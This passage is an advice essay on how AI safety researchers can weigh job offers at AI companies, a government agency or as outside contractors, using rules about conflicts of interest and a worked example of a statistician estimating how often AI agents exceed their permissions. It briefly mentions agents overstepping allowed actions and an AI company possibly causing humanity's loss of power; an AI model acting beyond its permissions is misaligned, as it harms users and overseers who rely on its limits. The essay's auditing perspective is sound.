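The rule can bias her towards refusing. A reviewer may feel responsible if he approves a job that turns out badly, but nobody will blame him if she turns down a good one. He may also lack confidential information that she isn't allowed to share. He will probably be more useful if she asks him to check particular estimates, such as how often her managers would listen, than if she asks him whether to take the job.

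### Count how many like-minded people are already inside

Before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith considered the objection that the company already employs too much of the AI safety community's talent, and he thought the concern was real. People who work together may start to think alike, and researchers may hesitate to criticise a company that employs so many of their friends. The concentration could also distort who has status in the field, take people from places where they would be more useful, and leave the field too exposed to the failure of one company.

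He joined anyway. The work on Claude's character suited him much better than anything comparable elsewhere, and he saw some benefit in having many colleagues with the same concerns. This is a reasonable defence of his choice, but many other good candidates could say the same about their own jobs at Anthropic, and the field would become more concentrated each time one of them joined. The rule makes each candidate consider the others. The rule also follows from the calculation in which adding one insider to a group of outside advisers improved the group's advice, but adding more made it worse.

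If the tester follows this rule, she will tend to pick companies with few safety researchers. Todd likes the idea of having some at every leading company because the alternative seems frightening to him. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, and that most people who think a company is reckless couldn't cope with trying to improve it from inside. A lone safety researcher might quit before achieving anything, or slowly adopt her colleagues' views.

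A headcount can also be misleading. Fifty safety researchers may include nobody who can do the tester's work. She should count the people who would approach her question as she would, and then how many of them are working on it outside the company.

### Do not act as public judge of an institution that pays you

This rule is an inference from the experiments on disclosure, in which listeners who knew about an adviser's stake usually corrected for it badly. Anthropic applies part of the rule by saying independent evaluators shouldn't hold its equity. 80,000 Hours raises a similar concern about company staff who work on government policy, because they help shape rules for their own employer and its competitors.

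Under the rule, the tester could still measure the danger of her employer's models and publish her methods and data. She would not tell the public whether the company as a whole is safe or responsible, and would leave that judgement to someone it doesn't pay. Carlsmith came close to breaking the rule when he wrote, shortly before he started, that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He was open about his doubts and his conflict of interest, but readers still have to decide how much of his judgement to believe.

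The rule would do harm if it stopped insiders from warning people. In the same essay, Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important role in, humanity's extinction or complete loss of power. That is also a public judgement of a company that was about to pay him, but it is more credible because it went against his financial interest. Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI was valuable because he had worked there. The rule should therefore apply mainly to reassurance. An insider who sees a serious danger should report what she knows, even if she can't judge her employer impartially.

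### Three offers to a statistician

Suppose a company reports that its AI agents go beyond what they are allowed to do about once in every million tasks. A university statistician suspects the true rate is closer to one in 10,000 and wants to find out. He has three offers.

The company offers him a permanent post on its safety team. He would receive shares that vest over four years and could study complete records of a million tasks, but he would need the company's approval to publish.

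A government agency offers him a two-year secondment, during which his university would keep employing him and hold his post open. He could study records the company has given the agency, which cover 50,000 tasks. He would need the agency's approval to publish. Its officials are writing rules on how companies report such incidents and want his help.

The company also offers him a part-time contract to study 5,000 records as an outsider. It would pay him a fee equal to a tenth of his income, and he could publish whatever he finds after a 60-day security review.

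A month before any of these offers arrived, he wrote that he would take a post only if other people could eventually check his results.

| Rule | Company post | Government secondment | Outside contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the role first | Useful if managers act on his results | Useful for writing the reporting rules | Useful if the sample is large enough |
| Worth having if he changes nobody's mind | No, unless he can publish | Only if the agency clears his results | Yes, because others can use what he publishes |
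| Meets the conditions he wrote | No | Only with a firm promise on clearance | Yes |
| Least dependent with enough access | More access than he needs | Enough access | Too little access |
| Can afford to leave | Harder as the shares grow in value | Yes, his university post is waiting | Yes |
| Someone published an unwelcome result and stayed | One stayed and one left | No cases yet | One contractor did and got a second contract |
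| A friend with no stake approves | No, because of the shares | Yes | Not with so few records |
| Like-minded people inside | About twenty | Two | None on this question |
| Not a public judge of the payer | He can't vouch for the company | He can judge the company but not the agency | The company would be paying for his verdict |

He can check the access rule with some arithmetic, assuming that every set of records is a random sample. If his suspicion is right, 5,000 records should contain half a violation on average, and there is a 61% chance that they contain none, in which case he would have learned very little. A single violation would be strong evidence against the company's figure, since there would be only a 0.5% chance of seeing one if that figure were correct.

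If he is right, the agency's 50,000 records should contain about five violations, with a 96% chance of at least two. If the company is right, the chance of at least two is only about 0.1%, so these records would almost certainly show him which figure is closer to the truth. The company's million records would let him measure the rate with a typical error of about 10%, but he doesn't need that precision to answer his question.

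### Where the rules conflict

The contract gives him the most freedom to publish, but it limits his access to records, and the public may doubt his findings. If he reports that the company's figure is correct, readers will notice that the company paid him. Before choosing, he could ask for 50,000 randomly chosen records instead of 5,000, refuse the fee, and ask his university or a grant-maker to pay for his time. If the company agrees, the contract becomes the best offer under nearly every rule.

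If it refuses, the rules about dependence and like-minded people favour the secondment, but the rule about changing nobody's mind counts against it. Much of the secondment's value comes from helping officials write better reporting rules. If they ignore him and the agency also refuses to clear his paper, he will have spent two years learning something he can't tell anyone. This could happen, since the US government's centre for testing AI models had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

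The company post has the best data and the most colleagues who could find mistakes in his work. He would give up both if he followed the rules about dependence and like-minded people. That might be a mistake if he had a different question, such as which changes in training reduce violations. He would then have to run experiments on the company's models, and he couldn't do that in either of the other positions.

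### Which rules should come first

He can follow some of the rules whichever offer he takes, so he should write down his conditions, build up savings, find a reviewer and decline to vouch for whoever pays him. The other rules help him choose between offers, and when they conflict, he should give priority to those that deal with the larger unknown.

He can find the larger unknown by redoing the tester's calculation of error and influence, changing one estimate at a time. Suppose that in the company post his bias could be from 3 to 12 points, and the chance that managers listen to him could be from 5% to 30%. In the secondment, his bias could be from 1 to 5 points, because his pay doesn't depend on the company, but the chance that officials listen could be from 2% to 40%. The table shows the expected gain at each end of each range, with the other estimate held at a middle value.

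| | Lowest to highest bias | Lowest to highest influence |
|---|---|---|
| Company post | 14.9 to −5.4 | 3.0 to 17.7 |
| Government secondment | 18.8 to 14.0 | 1.7 to 34.4 |

In the company post, bias is the larger unknown. If it is at the high end, his advice does harm instead of good, and being heard more often would increase that harm. He should therefore give priority to the rules about choosing the least dependent position, being able to leave, and counting like-minded people, all of which count against the post.

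In the secondment, the larger unknown is how much influence he would have. The rules about changing nobody's mind and about unwelcome results should come first, and the agency hasn't yet satisfied either. He could ask which official will decide on the reporting rules and talk to someone who has advised that person before. He could also ask the agency to agree to object to a paper only on stated security grounds, and to let him publish if it hasn't objected within 60 days. The secondment would be worth taking on those terms even if the officials ignored him. If he can't get them, he should probably stay at his university and keep asking the company for more records.

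The ranges are guesses, and he could shrink one of them to favour the offer he likes, so the reviewer should see them before he uses them. If he can't tell which unknown is larger, he should prefer whichever position is shortest and easiest to leave, since he will learn more about both unknowns after he starts. But by then he will have a stake in the conclusion, so he should decide before he starts when he will reconsider and who will check his reasoning.
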